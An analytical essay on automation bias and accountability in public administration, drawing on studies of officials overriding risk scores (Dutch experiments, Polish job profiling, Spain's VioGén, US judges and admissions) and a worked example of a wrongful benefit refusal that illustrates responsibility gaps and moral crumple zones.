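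Not every refusal to follow a score is aversion, however. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which covered 207 reports of alleged maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned some of the teams to see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The researchers found only two decisions that caseworkers changed because of a high score. (The 207 reports include those that teams discussed without a score, so this is not a rate of two in 207.)

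Eiermann and colleagues found no principled resistance to the tool among caseworkers, who paid attention to very high and very low scores but tended to ignore those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they often said that the model gave too much weight to a family's history and had too little information about its present situation. Some of this scepticism was reasonable, because only 35 per cent of children with the highest score were later removed from home. But caseworkers could also have used these explanations to dismiss any score they disliked.

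Unlike the official with 40 files, these caseworkers discussed about five reports per meeting and had colleagues who could question a hasty judgement. They made their recommendations as a team, so no caseworker was solely responsible for departing from the score.

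## What experiments and case records show about deference

In three Dutch experiments, about nine out of ten people rejected a score that conflicted with other evidence. In Poland, job centre staff accepted the computer's classification of an unemployed person more than 99 times out of 100. Experiments and case records measure different things, so these findings don't necessarily conflict, even though everyone involved was free to disagree with the output. An experimenter can choose a doubtful output and show participants the reason to doubt it. A case record shows what an official did about a real person, but rarely whether the output was right.

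### Which teacher to dismiss

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) reported the Dutch experiments in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They were inspired by the case of an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score, despite a good record. They asked participants to imagine sitting on a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well the teacher would perform. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

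The researchers told a randomly chosen group of participants that an algorithm had produced the scores, and told the rest that human consultants had. Everyone read that the method was 95 per cent accurate. The comparison is needed because people may follow any number that looks authoritative, whether it comes from a machine or a person. If they defer to machines in particular, participants who were told about the algorithm should be more likely to dismiss the teacher with the lowest score.

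The first two experiments, in February and March 2020, used members of the public, who can sit on Dutch school boards. The third, in February 2021, used civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies. The table shows how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
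| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the three experiments found automation bias. In the two with members of the public, the differences were small enough to be chance, even when the results were combined. In the third, civil servants were significantly less likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the human experts.

The civil servants had a particular reason for distrust, because the Dutch government had resigned weeks earlier over the childcare benefits scandal, which involved a discriminatory risk model. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance (6.9 per cent against 8.8). This supports the researchers' view that the scandal caused the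 distrust, although people who follow such news may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

The experiments show that people who notice a conflict between a score and other evidence do not automatically side with the machine. But the evaluation was next to the score in a three-row table, whereas an official may have to find a contradictory payslip somewhere in a long file. The experiments do not show whether people would notice a conflict that was harder to find. In Skitka's flight simulator, where students had to keep checking the gauges themselves, they followed most of the wrong instructions.

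The task also had no correct answer. Participants knew that the score was 95 per cent accurate but had no accuracy figure for the personnel officer, so those who trusted the score may have had the better reason for their choice. Some of the nine in ten who rejected it could have been ignoring good advice.

The results are also several years old. In the two experiments with the public, only 21 per cent of those who saw the algorithm's score said they had already known that public bodies used algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warned that deference could grow as officials gain experience of systems that usually work, as it seems to have done in aviation.

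### Scores that fit a stereotype

The second and third experiments also tested for selective adherence, the tendency to follow an output more readily when it matches existing beliefs, including stereotypes. For some participants, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the others, all three teachers had typical Dutch surnames. The analysis covered only participants of Dutch descent. The table again shows how many dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

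| Participants | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| 792 members of the public | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| 792 members of the public | Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| 1,203 civil servants | Human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across human and algorithmic advice combined, 12.3 per cent of the public dismissed the low-scoring teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent dismissed the one with the Dutch surname. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat this as evidence of selective adherence to both kinds of advice. Other researchers have restated the finding more simply. For example, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, cite the study as showing that decision-makers are more likely to trust AI recommendations that fit their stereotypes.

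The full results do not support that summary well. Most of the gap came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. Of these, 25 out of 194 dismissed El Amrani, and 12 out of 193 dismissed the teacher with the Dutch surname. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 22 out of 189 and 23 out of 216, a difference of one percentage point. The contrast between human and algorithmic advice could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that algorithms reduce the problem either. Even the combined gap was statistically significant only on a test that looked for a difference in the predicted direction (p = 0.042), not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083).

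The civil servants did the opposite and dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname less often (5.0 per cent against 8.3). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. They also find it plausible that the civil servants gave the answers they thought looked best, because a panel linked to the government had invited them. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also does not show that civil servants treat real claimants this way, because people can easily avoid looking prejudiced in a survey.

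Stronger signs of selective adherence come from the United States. In Green and Chen's 2019 laboratory studies, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe, members of the public predicted whether defendants would reoffend. They followed an algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. However, the studies did not compare the algorithm's advice with human advice, so they cannot show whether an algorithm makes such prejudice worse than a colleague's opinion would.

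### What police officers already believed

Selten's team tested a different kind of prior belief, the professional judgement of Dutch police officers. In May and June 2021, 124 officers worked through up to three scenarios in which suspects had fled a crime. In each scenario, officers chose which of two places to go to, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. The team had learned from earlier interviews which place experienced officers would prefer. After a raid on a cash machine, for example, experienced officers expected the robbers to escape by motorway in a fast car.

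Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched that judgement. Where the system gave no explanation, their average trust was 5.26 out of 7 for matching recommendations and 4.73 for the others. The more they trusted a recommendation, the more likely they were to follow it. Adding a short explanation made no significant difference. In a later experiment on predictive policing, reported in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), the 12 expert and 180 lay participants often showed confirmation bias whatever form of explanation they saw.

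Selten and colleagues also call their result confirmation bias, but it could equally reflect good judgment. If robbers nearly always use the motorway, a recommendation to wait near it is more likely to be right. The scenarios had no correct answer, so the study could not distinguish expertise from prejudice.

Even so, an officer can catch a system's mistake only if it looks wrong to the officer. If the officer holds a false belief, and the system has learned from police records created by officers who shared it, the system's output will match that belief and appear to confirm it.

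### Poland's three profiles

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes how the software calculated a score from 24 facts about each person, eight from registration and the rest from an interview in which staff matched their answers to fixed options. Staff could accept or change the resulting profile. People in the third profile, about 30 per cent of the total, were in practice offered little help.

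Early statistics indicated that staff changed the profile in just under one in 100 cases. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, in *Time to Question if We Should*, put acceptance at 99.4 per cent, citing a 2015 report on the system. A later estimate was that staff changed fewer than 4 per cent of profiles.

These figures do not mean that staff trusted the software. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent concluded that the system should change. Delobelle and colleagues report that staff accepted profiles even when they knew them to be wrong. AlgorithmWatch explains that staff mostly lacked time to consider cases in detail and that some feared trouble with their supervisors. The system also recorded each time staff overruled it.

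Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents, who already had difficulty finding work, were more likely to end up in the third profile, which reduced their chance of getting help. The government decided to abolish profiling by the end of 2019, after the constitutional court ruled that parliament should have specified which data the system used.

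The official override rate probably understates how often staff departed from the software. An official who wanted a different profile could choose different answers during the interview, and some did. The record would then show that the official had accepted the software's profile. A researcher counting overrides would miss the official's intervention, and so would a supervisor or a court.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes an ethnographic study by Brayne and Christin of an American police department and a criminal court. Staff there resisted algorithmic tools, and where the tools took hold, discretion tended to move to less visible and less accountable parts of the work.

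### Spain's risk scores for domestic violence

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer asks a set of questions, and a formula turns the answers into a risk level that determines how much protection she receives. The officer can raise the level if the danger seems greater.

Police officers using VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of gender violence, kept its automatic result in 95 per cent of cases, according to a 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure but may be repeating the 2014 study, so it should not count as independent confirmation. According to a summary of the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raise the risk score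 even less often when they feel overworked.

Keeping the formula's result 95 per cent of the time may be sensible if the formula is usually right, so this figure alone does not show that an algorithm decides who gets protection, though Eticas comes close to saying so. Judging whether it is sensible would require knowing what happened to women at each level of risk, including those whose level an officer had raised. As of 2024 the government had not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). The government has also announced significant updates to the programme, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025), so the older figures may not describe current practice.

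### What an override rate can and cannot show

Suppose several offices each handle 1,000 cases with the same software. Each case has two possible outcomes, and the software recommends the wrong one in 50 of each office's cases. An override is correct if it reverses one of those 50 recommendations, and incorrect if it reverses one of the other 950.

| Office | Overrides | Correct overrides | Incorrect overrides | Wrong outputs followed | Wrong decisions in the end |
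|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Careful | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Careless | 50 | 5 | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Cautious | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The careful and careless offices both override 5 per cent of the software's outputs, but the careless office makes more than four times as many wrong decisions. It would make fewer if it accepted every output. Its officials still do better than chance, because their 50 overrides catch five wrong outputs and 50 chosen at random would catch only two or three. The cautious office follows the software in 99 per cent of cases and still makes fewer wrong decisions than the software would alone.

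A low override rate limits how many of the software's errors officials can have corrected, though it does not prove that they defer too much. If the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases and officials override a share *o*, they must have followed wrong outputs in at least *e* − *o* of all cases, even if every override was correct. Polish staff changed 0.6 per cent of profiles in the early figures. If 5 per cent of all profiles were wrong, staff left errors in at least 4.4 per cent of them all, or 88 per cent of the wrong profiles. This calculation requires an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong, which public bodies seldom publish.

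In Poland, it is unclear even what counts as a wrong profile. The law required help to suit the person's needs, but the ministry had adjusted the formula to put a planned share of people into each profile, initially 60 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in each of the others. Someone near a boundary could therefore fall on one side of it for budgetary reasons. Nobody had tested whether the profiles matched people's needs, so the software's accuracy hardly justified accepting such a profile without question.

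A count of overrides also does not measure the size of the errors. Suppose software miscalculates 50 benefit payments, 40 of them by £5 and ten by £300. An official who corrects the 40 small errors has corrected 80 per cent of the mistakes but only £200 of the £3,200 total error.

Pokharel and colleagues model caseworkers who ration a limited number of overrides, and their model leads to a similar warning. If every possible benefit of an override were ten times as large, the value of saving one for later would also be ten times as large, so the caseworker would override exactly as often. The researchers prove this for any number of cases, under certain assumptions about how the benefits vary. Two offices could therefore have identical override rates even though one's overrides did ten times as much good.

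The St. Louis records also show that departures from the usual assignment pattern were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and the timing of arrivals might explain this. Nothing suggests that the usual assignments were worse on Mondays, so the rate of departures can evidently change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the default.

### When the score is wrong

A more informative test is whether officials override wrong outputs more often than right ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) examined this at an American child welfare hotline, where some of the risk scores shown to staff were incorrect. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the study, staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was incorrect, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

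This is some of the best evidence that human review can work. The staff could be useful while rejecting few outputs, as long as they rejected the right ones. They could probably identify these because they had information that did not depend on the score, as Allegheny County's call screeners did when they recognised retaliation reports.

Staff in Allegheny County also made the results more equal. An analysis by Cheng and colleagues, again as described by Lee's team, compared the screeners' decisions with what the algorithm alone would have produced. The rates at which black and white children were selected for investigation differed by 9 per cent with the screeners and 20 per cent with the algorithm alone. The smaller gap is hard to explain if the screeners were simply copying the score, though it does not by itself prove that the right families were investigated.

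Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring an automated system were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations, like an official who corrects £5 errors but misses £300 ones. An organisation with such monitors could truthfully report that its staff intervene regularly, even though they are less likely to do so when the errors are largest.

Lee's team suggests that the difference lies in the kind of oversight. Human involvement can make decisions worse when it is mechanical, meaning that the person monitors outputs with little room for judgement. The hotline staff, by contrast, assessed the reports themselves. This explanation seems plausible, but the studies cannot confirm it because they also differ in many other ways, including the task and the people. A public body should test whether its own officials resemble the hotline staff by comparing their overrides with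 a sample of cases for which it has independently established the right answer.

### Judges and risk scores

American judges have used risk scores for longer than most officials, and their records show that overrides can also introduce unfairness. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring a risk assessment before judges decided whether to hold defendants until trial. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe a 2018 study by Stevenson, which compared the state's records before and after the change. Judges released more defendants at first, but the increase had almost disappeared within a few years. They were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one.

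Albright studied a Kentucky reform under which the scores produced a recommended default. According to Lee and colleagues, judges more often overrode the default to impose harsher bail conditions on black defendants than on comparable white defendants. The judges' discretion therefore widened the racial gap in detention, while the screeners' discretion in Allegheny County had narrowed a racial gap. Judges may know facts about defendants that the records omit, but those facts could explain the pattern only if they counted against black defendants more often than against white defendants with the same score.

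These findings are stronger evidence of selective adherence than the Dutch surname experiment because they concern working judges and real defendants. They also show that a judge's freedom to disagree benefits a defendant only if the judge uses it fairly.

Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing people convicted of felonies. Judges gave longer sentences for higher scores and shorter ones for lower scores. But they were lenient towards young defendants with high scores, and they used the scores less over time. Public safety did not improve as the tool's designers had expected.

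The judges' leniency toward young defendants may have led to the right sentences even where it looks wrong as a prediction of reoffending. A risk score predicts whether someone will offend again, and young people often do. A sentence also has to reflect how much the person is to blame, and many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy. In a benefits office, the law usually determines the correct answer, at least in principle, so researchers can more easily tell whether an override was correct.

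Judges may also give a score little weight. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score used in pretrial release decisions. Giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. Together with the Virginia findings, this suggests that judges do not generally follow the computer's recommendations.

### Two scores for one applicant

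Most of these studies require researchers to decide which outputs were wrong, which may be impossible where reasonable officials could disagree. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem with a randomised experiment at a highly selective American university. During the 2021–22 admissions cycle, they built two models that predicted each applicant's chance of admission. The models were similarly accurate overall, but because they were trained on slightly different past data, they placed more than 70 per cent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

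For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers chose at random which of two models' scores the admissions officers would see. They found little evidence that showing officers the higher score meaningfully raised an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the two models disagreed substantially. If officers had simply followed the scores, applicants would have been admitted more often when the higher one was shown.

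The clever design avoided the unfairness to applicants of knowingly showing officers a worse score, because the university had no reason to prefer either model. Unlike the Dutch surveys, the experiment also took place during real work with consequences.

The setting still favours human judgement. Officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the university set no threshold for automatic acceptance or rejection. The score came without a recommendation, so officers had none to justify departing from. A benefits official who sees "Refuse" with an approval button below it is in a different position. The score also predicted what admissions officers would probably decide, so it may have told them little they could not see for themselves.

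The experiment compared scores from two models, both trained on the university's earlier decisions. If those decisions were biased, both scores could push officers in the same direction, and the comparison would not reveal it. The result is good evidence that arbitrary differences between models need not change the decision an applicant receives, but it cannot show that officers would resist an error both models shared.

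### Busy officials and generated text

None of the Dutch participants had a queue of files. Those in the teacher experiments made one decision, and the police officers made at most three. The American admissions officers faced a growing number of applications, but the researchers varied the scores the officers saw, not their workload. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the official from the previous section who has time to check 11 cases out of 40.

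Rough field evidence suggests that time pressure increases deference. Polish staff gave lack of time as the main reason for accepting profiles. Spanish officers reportedly raised fewer scores when they felt overworked, but feeling overworked is not a measure of caseload, and busy officers may also have received different kinds of cases. The pathology experiment varied time pressure directly, but its participants were not deciding benefit claims.

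An agency that wanted better evidence could compare the same officials at different caseloads and have specialists re-examine a random sample of the outputs those officials accepted. It would have to count the errors the officials missed, because a fall in overrides during busy weeks could also mean that the software made fewer mistakes.

Generated text is harder to study, because a summary usually makes no recommendation that an official could follow or override. An official may form a view from an asylum summary and write a decision that nobody would classify as following or rejecting an output. The Home Office's pilot could not show what officials do when a summary omits a threat or an arrest, because specialists had already removed the faulty summaries.

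The method from the admissions experiment might help here. Researchers could prepare two accurate summaries of the same interview, one opening with the claimant's reasons for fleeing and the other with the dates and places in the account, and choose at random which one the official sees. If officials granted protection more often after reading one version than the other, the way the summary was written would be influencing decisions, even if every official sincerely believed otherwise.

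## How responsibility for a shared decision becomes unclear

When an official follows a wrong output and a claimant loses money, several people have usually contributed to the mistake. One signed the letter, and others wrote the software, bought it or decided how many cases the official had to finish that day. Anyone who wants to hold them to account has to find out what each knew and could have changed.

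### One wrongful refusal

Suppose the disability allowance pays £300 a month to disabled people who earn less than £1,000 a month. Leila applies in May. She earns £700 a month from one job. She also had a second job that paid £450 a month, but it ended in March. She says so on the form and attaches a letter from her former employer.

The tax records still show the second job, because the employer has not reported that it ended. The agency's software copies both wages from the records, calculates an income of £1,150, recommends a refusal and drafts the refusal letter. An official with 40 cases to decide that day signs it without opening the employer's letter. Leila appeals and wins, but by then she has gone without £1,200 over four months.

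A private supplier made the software that matches applications to tax records. A developer in the agency's digital team wrote the rule that the tax record prevails whenever it differs from what the claimant declared. Before the launch, the supplier tested the system on 5,000 old applications, and it wrongly recommended refusing 50 of them, mostly because of jobs that had ended. The supplier reported this to the developer's team, but nobody told the manager of the benefits office. The minister approved the launch after reading in a briefing that an official would take every decision.

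| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed | Whom they can point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | The recommendation, and that the file contained more | This refusal, by reading the file and overriding the output | The manager, who set the target of 40 cases |
| Manager | That staff could not read every file | The target, and which cases get a full check | The developer's team, which did not pass on the test result |
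| Developer | The rule and its error rate, but nothing about Leila | The rule, for example by exempting jobs that a claimant says have ended | The official, whose task was to catch mistakes |
| Supplier | The test result | The product, including any warnings on the screen | The agency, which accepted the result and chose the rule |
| Minister | That an official would take every decision | The launch, the budget and the policy | The civil servants who wrote the briefing |

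Every entry in the last column is a fair point. The developer didn't change the rule because the team expected officials to catch the rule's mistakes. The manager set a target of 40 because the software had apparently done most of the work already. Each relied on the other's part of the process as the safeguard.

The agency could have predicted this result. Suppose it decides 60,000 applications a year. If the error rate found in the test holds, the software will wrongly recommend about 600 refusals. Officials who have time to check 11 in every 40 cases, chosen at random, will check about 165 of those refusals and send out the other 435 unchecked. The developer knew the error rate and the manager knew the caseload, but nobody had both numbers, so nobody made this calculation.

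### Explanation, judgement and consequences

Leila's case runs into trouble at each of the three stages of accountability that Bovens describes.

When an applicant asks why the agency refused her, the official can only repeat that her income was over the limit. The developer can explain the rule but has never seen her file. The supplier can explain how the software matched her to the tax records. Somebody would have to put these accounts together, probably months later. In *AI and Public Law* (2025), the UK Supreme Court judge Philip Sales explained that courts are wary of reasons a public body produces after the event, because even an honest decision-maker may shape them to meet the challenge. Sales thinks courts might accept later explanations more readily for automated decisions, since automated systems often cannot produce reasons at the time. But courts should take particular care when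 the official accountable for the system cannot explain its output.

The tribunal that hears Leila's appeal has to decide whether her income was below the limit, and finds from the employer's letter that it was. It does not need to ask about the developer's rule or the manager's target, so it corrects the refusal without discovering the cause. A parliamentary committee could question the minister about both, but only if somebody had noticed that many refusals had gone wrong in the same way.

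The agency pays Leila what it owes her, and the official, whose name is on the file, may get a reprimand. If nothing else happens, the next claimant whose job has just ended will get the same recommendation, and the official will still have time to check only 11 of 40 files.

Madalina Busuioc, who co-wrote the paper on the Dutch school-board experiments, examined these stages in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). She argued that a lack of information at the start damages the later stages, because a forum that does not understand a system cannot ask good questions about it or judge the people who use it. Complex models cause part of this problem, and suppliers who treat their methods as trade secrets make it worse. Busuioc therefore prefers interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

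An interpretable system would not have been enough to protect Leila. The rule that harmed her is one sentence long and no supplier kept it secret, but the tribunal had no reason to ask for it. Busuioc's argument applies better to a case where the forum asks and nobody can give a useful answer.

### Could nobody be responsible?

Some philosophers think that software can cause harm for which no person is responsible, as Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004). Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is held responsible for what it does. But a machine that learns may behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle, and Matthias concluded that they cannot be morally responsible or liable for that behavior. He argued that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility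 cannot bridge.

Leila's refusal does not fit this description. The software followed a hand-written rule, and anyone who read it could have predicted what it would do with an out-of-date tax record. Responsibility was hard to assign because the relevant knowledge was split among different people.

Now suppose the agency had used a learned model, which recommended refusing Leila for reasons nobody could reconstruct. Nobody could have predicted that Leila would be refused, but with the same test result, the agency could still have predicted about 600 wrong recommendations a year. People are often held responsible for risks of this kind. A council that knows a junction causes ten crashes a year can be at fault for leaving it as it is, even though it cannot know who will crash next. An agency can also stop updating a model before launch, so that it tests the same version its staff will use.

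Matthias's argument is stronger when tests are misleading. After Amsterdam corrected its welfare model, Smart Check, for bias against people without Dutch nationality, the model appeared to be biased against Dutch nationals instead when it was used live. It would be harsh to blame the designers for failing to predict that, but they could still be responsible for continuing to look for such problems. They did continue to look, and the city ended the pilot.

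Philosophers disagree about responsibility gaps. *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides them into those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who accept that they exist but see little reason for concern, and those who are concerned. Members of the last group disagree among themselves about whether anyone can fill the gaps.

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several problems. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), separate four of them, all of which one can look for in Leila's case:

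- A culpability gap means that nobody deserves blame for a harm. This is the gap Matthias had in mind. In Leila's case it probably does not exist, because several people deserve a little blame.
- A moral accountability gap means that people cannot explain their own conduct to others. The official has this problem, having no reason for the refusal except the output.
- A public accountability gap means that citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. Leila got her money but never learned about the rule.
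- An active responsibility gap means that people are unaware of their duties to prevent harm, or in no position to carry them out. The manager could have ordered a full check whenever a claimant reported that a job had ended, but had not seen the test result.

This division helps explain why a debate about blame can miss much of what went wrong. Even if a court assigned each of the five people an exact share of the blame, the next claimant would still get the wrong letter. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the problem is real and can be solved, but not by a new law or technical tool alone. They want designers to consider the software and the organisation around it together, so that both respond to the reasons and abilities of the people involved.

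Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella, in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2021), argue that when an algorithm takes over a task, some of the responsibility moves from the people in charge of the task into the structure of the algorithm. This describes the shift in power reasonably well, since the developer's rule influenced Leila's claim more than the official did. It is less convincing as an account of responsibility, because the developer chose the rule and the agency can change it, while the rule itself cannot give evidence to a tribunal or act differently next time.

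### The person nearest the harm

People sometimes blame someone who had little power to prevent the harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared such a person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room could only monitor the water level indirectly, and a misleading reading led the operators to switch off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had chosen to keep the reactor running even though the clogged pipe that set off the accident had caused trouble for weeks.

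Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the aircraft reduced its automatic protections, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this aircraft still had the old type. Elish accepts that the operators in both accidents made serious mistakes, but she objects that people who talk about "human error" usually mean the operator's error rather than the designer's.

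Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software fault. The public blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had found the cause. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents.

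A wrongful benefit refusal rarely makes the news, so the official is more likely to face internal discipline than public blame. The official who refused Leila also had more control than a pilot in a stalling aircraft, because opening the employer's letter would have settled the matter. But the official could not open every letter in 40 files. A manager who reprimands the official for missing this letter but keeps the target at 40 files is using the official as a crumple zone.

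Elish examined a few well-known accidents and the press coverage of them. These cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how often officials suffer from it. Elish also studied perceptions of blame and did not examine legal liability.

Ben Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that run almost entirely by themselves but include a human who rubber-stamps the result. Its examples are self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and social media moderation. Wagner argued that laws tend to regulate either human decisions or machine decisions, so a system can fall outside the rules for machines by including a nominal human who adds no real judgement and mainly serves as someone to hold liable.

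Britain's requirement of meaningful human involvement, now in Article 22A of the UK GDPR, partly addresses this problem, because approval without real review should not count. But someone has to discover that the official did not really review the decision, and the record of Leila's case shows an official with full authority to decide otherwise.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that the policies rest on the untested assumption that people can do so. If they cannot, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them, give the public a false sense of security, and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for failures to frontline staff. Green's examples include police facial recognition in Detroit and an Austrian tool for predicting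 jobseekers' prospects. In both cases, the authorities could say that a human made the final decision.

Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong if applied to every setting. Staff at the American child welfare hotline, who assessed each report themselves, followed wrong scores less often than right ones. The claim fits much better in Polish job centres, where staff accepted profiles they knew to be wrong.

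Green's other claim, that oversight policies legitimise bad systems, is harder to test. Proving it would require finding agencies that would have rejected a system if they could not have promised human oversight, and a survey of policies cannot provide that evidence. The claim is still plausible. Leila's minister, for example, approved the launch because the briefing said an official would make every decision, and never asked whether officials would have time to read the files.

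Green proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public would then review the justification before the agency could go ahead. In the invented agency, this process might have led someone to consider the error rate and the caseload together before the launch. But an agency that found the process too slow might keep a worse existing procedure.

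### Who pays, who explains and who corrects

The public authority remains legally responsible for the decision even when AI influenced it, as Samiul Huq notes in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026). A claimant does not have to work out which employee or contractor made the mistake.

In April 2026, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman found in *Salford City Council (25 009 850)* that the council had failed for three months to consider properly what it owed a homeless man, who slept rough as a result. The council agreed to apologise and pay him £1,500. The ombudsman found fault with the council as a whole, and there is no obvious reason why the finding would have been different if software had caused the delay.

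The authority cannot easily pass its responsibility to a regulator either. In an *Inquiry Closure Record* about algorithms that local authorities buy, the ICO concluded that each authority has to consider for itself whether the processing is necessary.

These rules determine who must compensate Leila, but they do not ensure that anyone can explain her refusal or will correct the rule that led to it. They may also give the agency little reason to try. Suppose each of the 435 people wrongly refused every year loses the same £1,200, and one in ten appeals. The agency repays about £52,000 and keeps about £470,000 that it owed to the others.

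Lilian Mitrou, Marijn Janssen and Euripidis Loukis conclude in *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government* (2021) that if humans always remain legally accountable, they need enough authority to control the system and deal with unwanted results. In Leila's agency, nobody below the minister could change both the rule and the caseload.

Another reply is that none of this is new. Many people contributed to administrative decisions long before software, and a clerk in 1975 could have copied Leila's old wage from an out-of-date paper card. In *The Automated State* (2024), David Freeman Engstrom notes that earlier technologies also raised worries about error, bias and the difficulty of supervising suppliers. Engstrom considers other problems more specific to AI, including that its models are opaque and cannot take part in democratic reason-giving.

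The reply is right that the problem existed before software, but this does not show that software leaves it unchanged. Clerks copying from cards would have made scattered mistakes, and some would have asked Leila about the job. The developer's rule makes the same mistake for everyone in her position, and the developer works in a different building from the people who see the files. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* argues more generally that responsibility becomes harder to assign as a system becomes more complex. Whether a particular agency is worse off depends on how it worked before.

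The best reply is that automated systems can leave a good audit trail, as Sales points out, while the frontline staff Lipsky studied kept sketchy and defensive files. A full log of Leila's case would show which tax record the software used, which rule it applied and whether the official opened the employer's letter. Once the agency understood the mistake, it could also search the log for everyone refused because of a job they had reported as ended, which it could not do with paper files, and pay them without waiting for them to appeal.

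Logs cover some people's conduct better than others'. The software can record to the second how long an official had a file open, but its log would not show the meeting where a manager set a target, the emails in which the developer's team discussed a test result, or the briefing a minister read on paper. An investigator who relied on the log would have precise evidence against the official and almost none against anyone else. Better records of frontline work could make a moral crumple zone more likely, unless the agency keeps equally good records of how it designed, tested and staffed the system.

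### The duty to inquire

English public law offers a way to examine the system itself through judicial review, in which a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully. The court can ask whether the body informed itself properly before deciding, but it does not usually decide whether the body reached the best outcome.

The leading case on this duty is a 1976 House of Lords decision about school selection. A newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools after its predecessor had agreed to abolish them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils before the new school year and ordered it to carry out the earlier plan. To decide whether the order was lawful, Lord Diplock considered whether the education secretary had asked the right question and taken reasonable steps to get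 the information needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that this duty should also apply when AI materially influences an official's decision. The authority would then have to look beyond the facts of the case and ask whether the system is suitable and reliable. How far it had to inquire would depend on the statute and on how heavily it relied on the system. In 2025, Sales suggested a similar Tameside-style duty to make a reasonable examination of the risk of bias.

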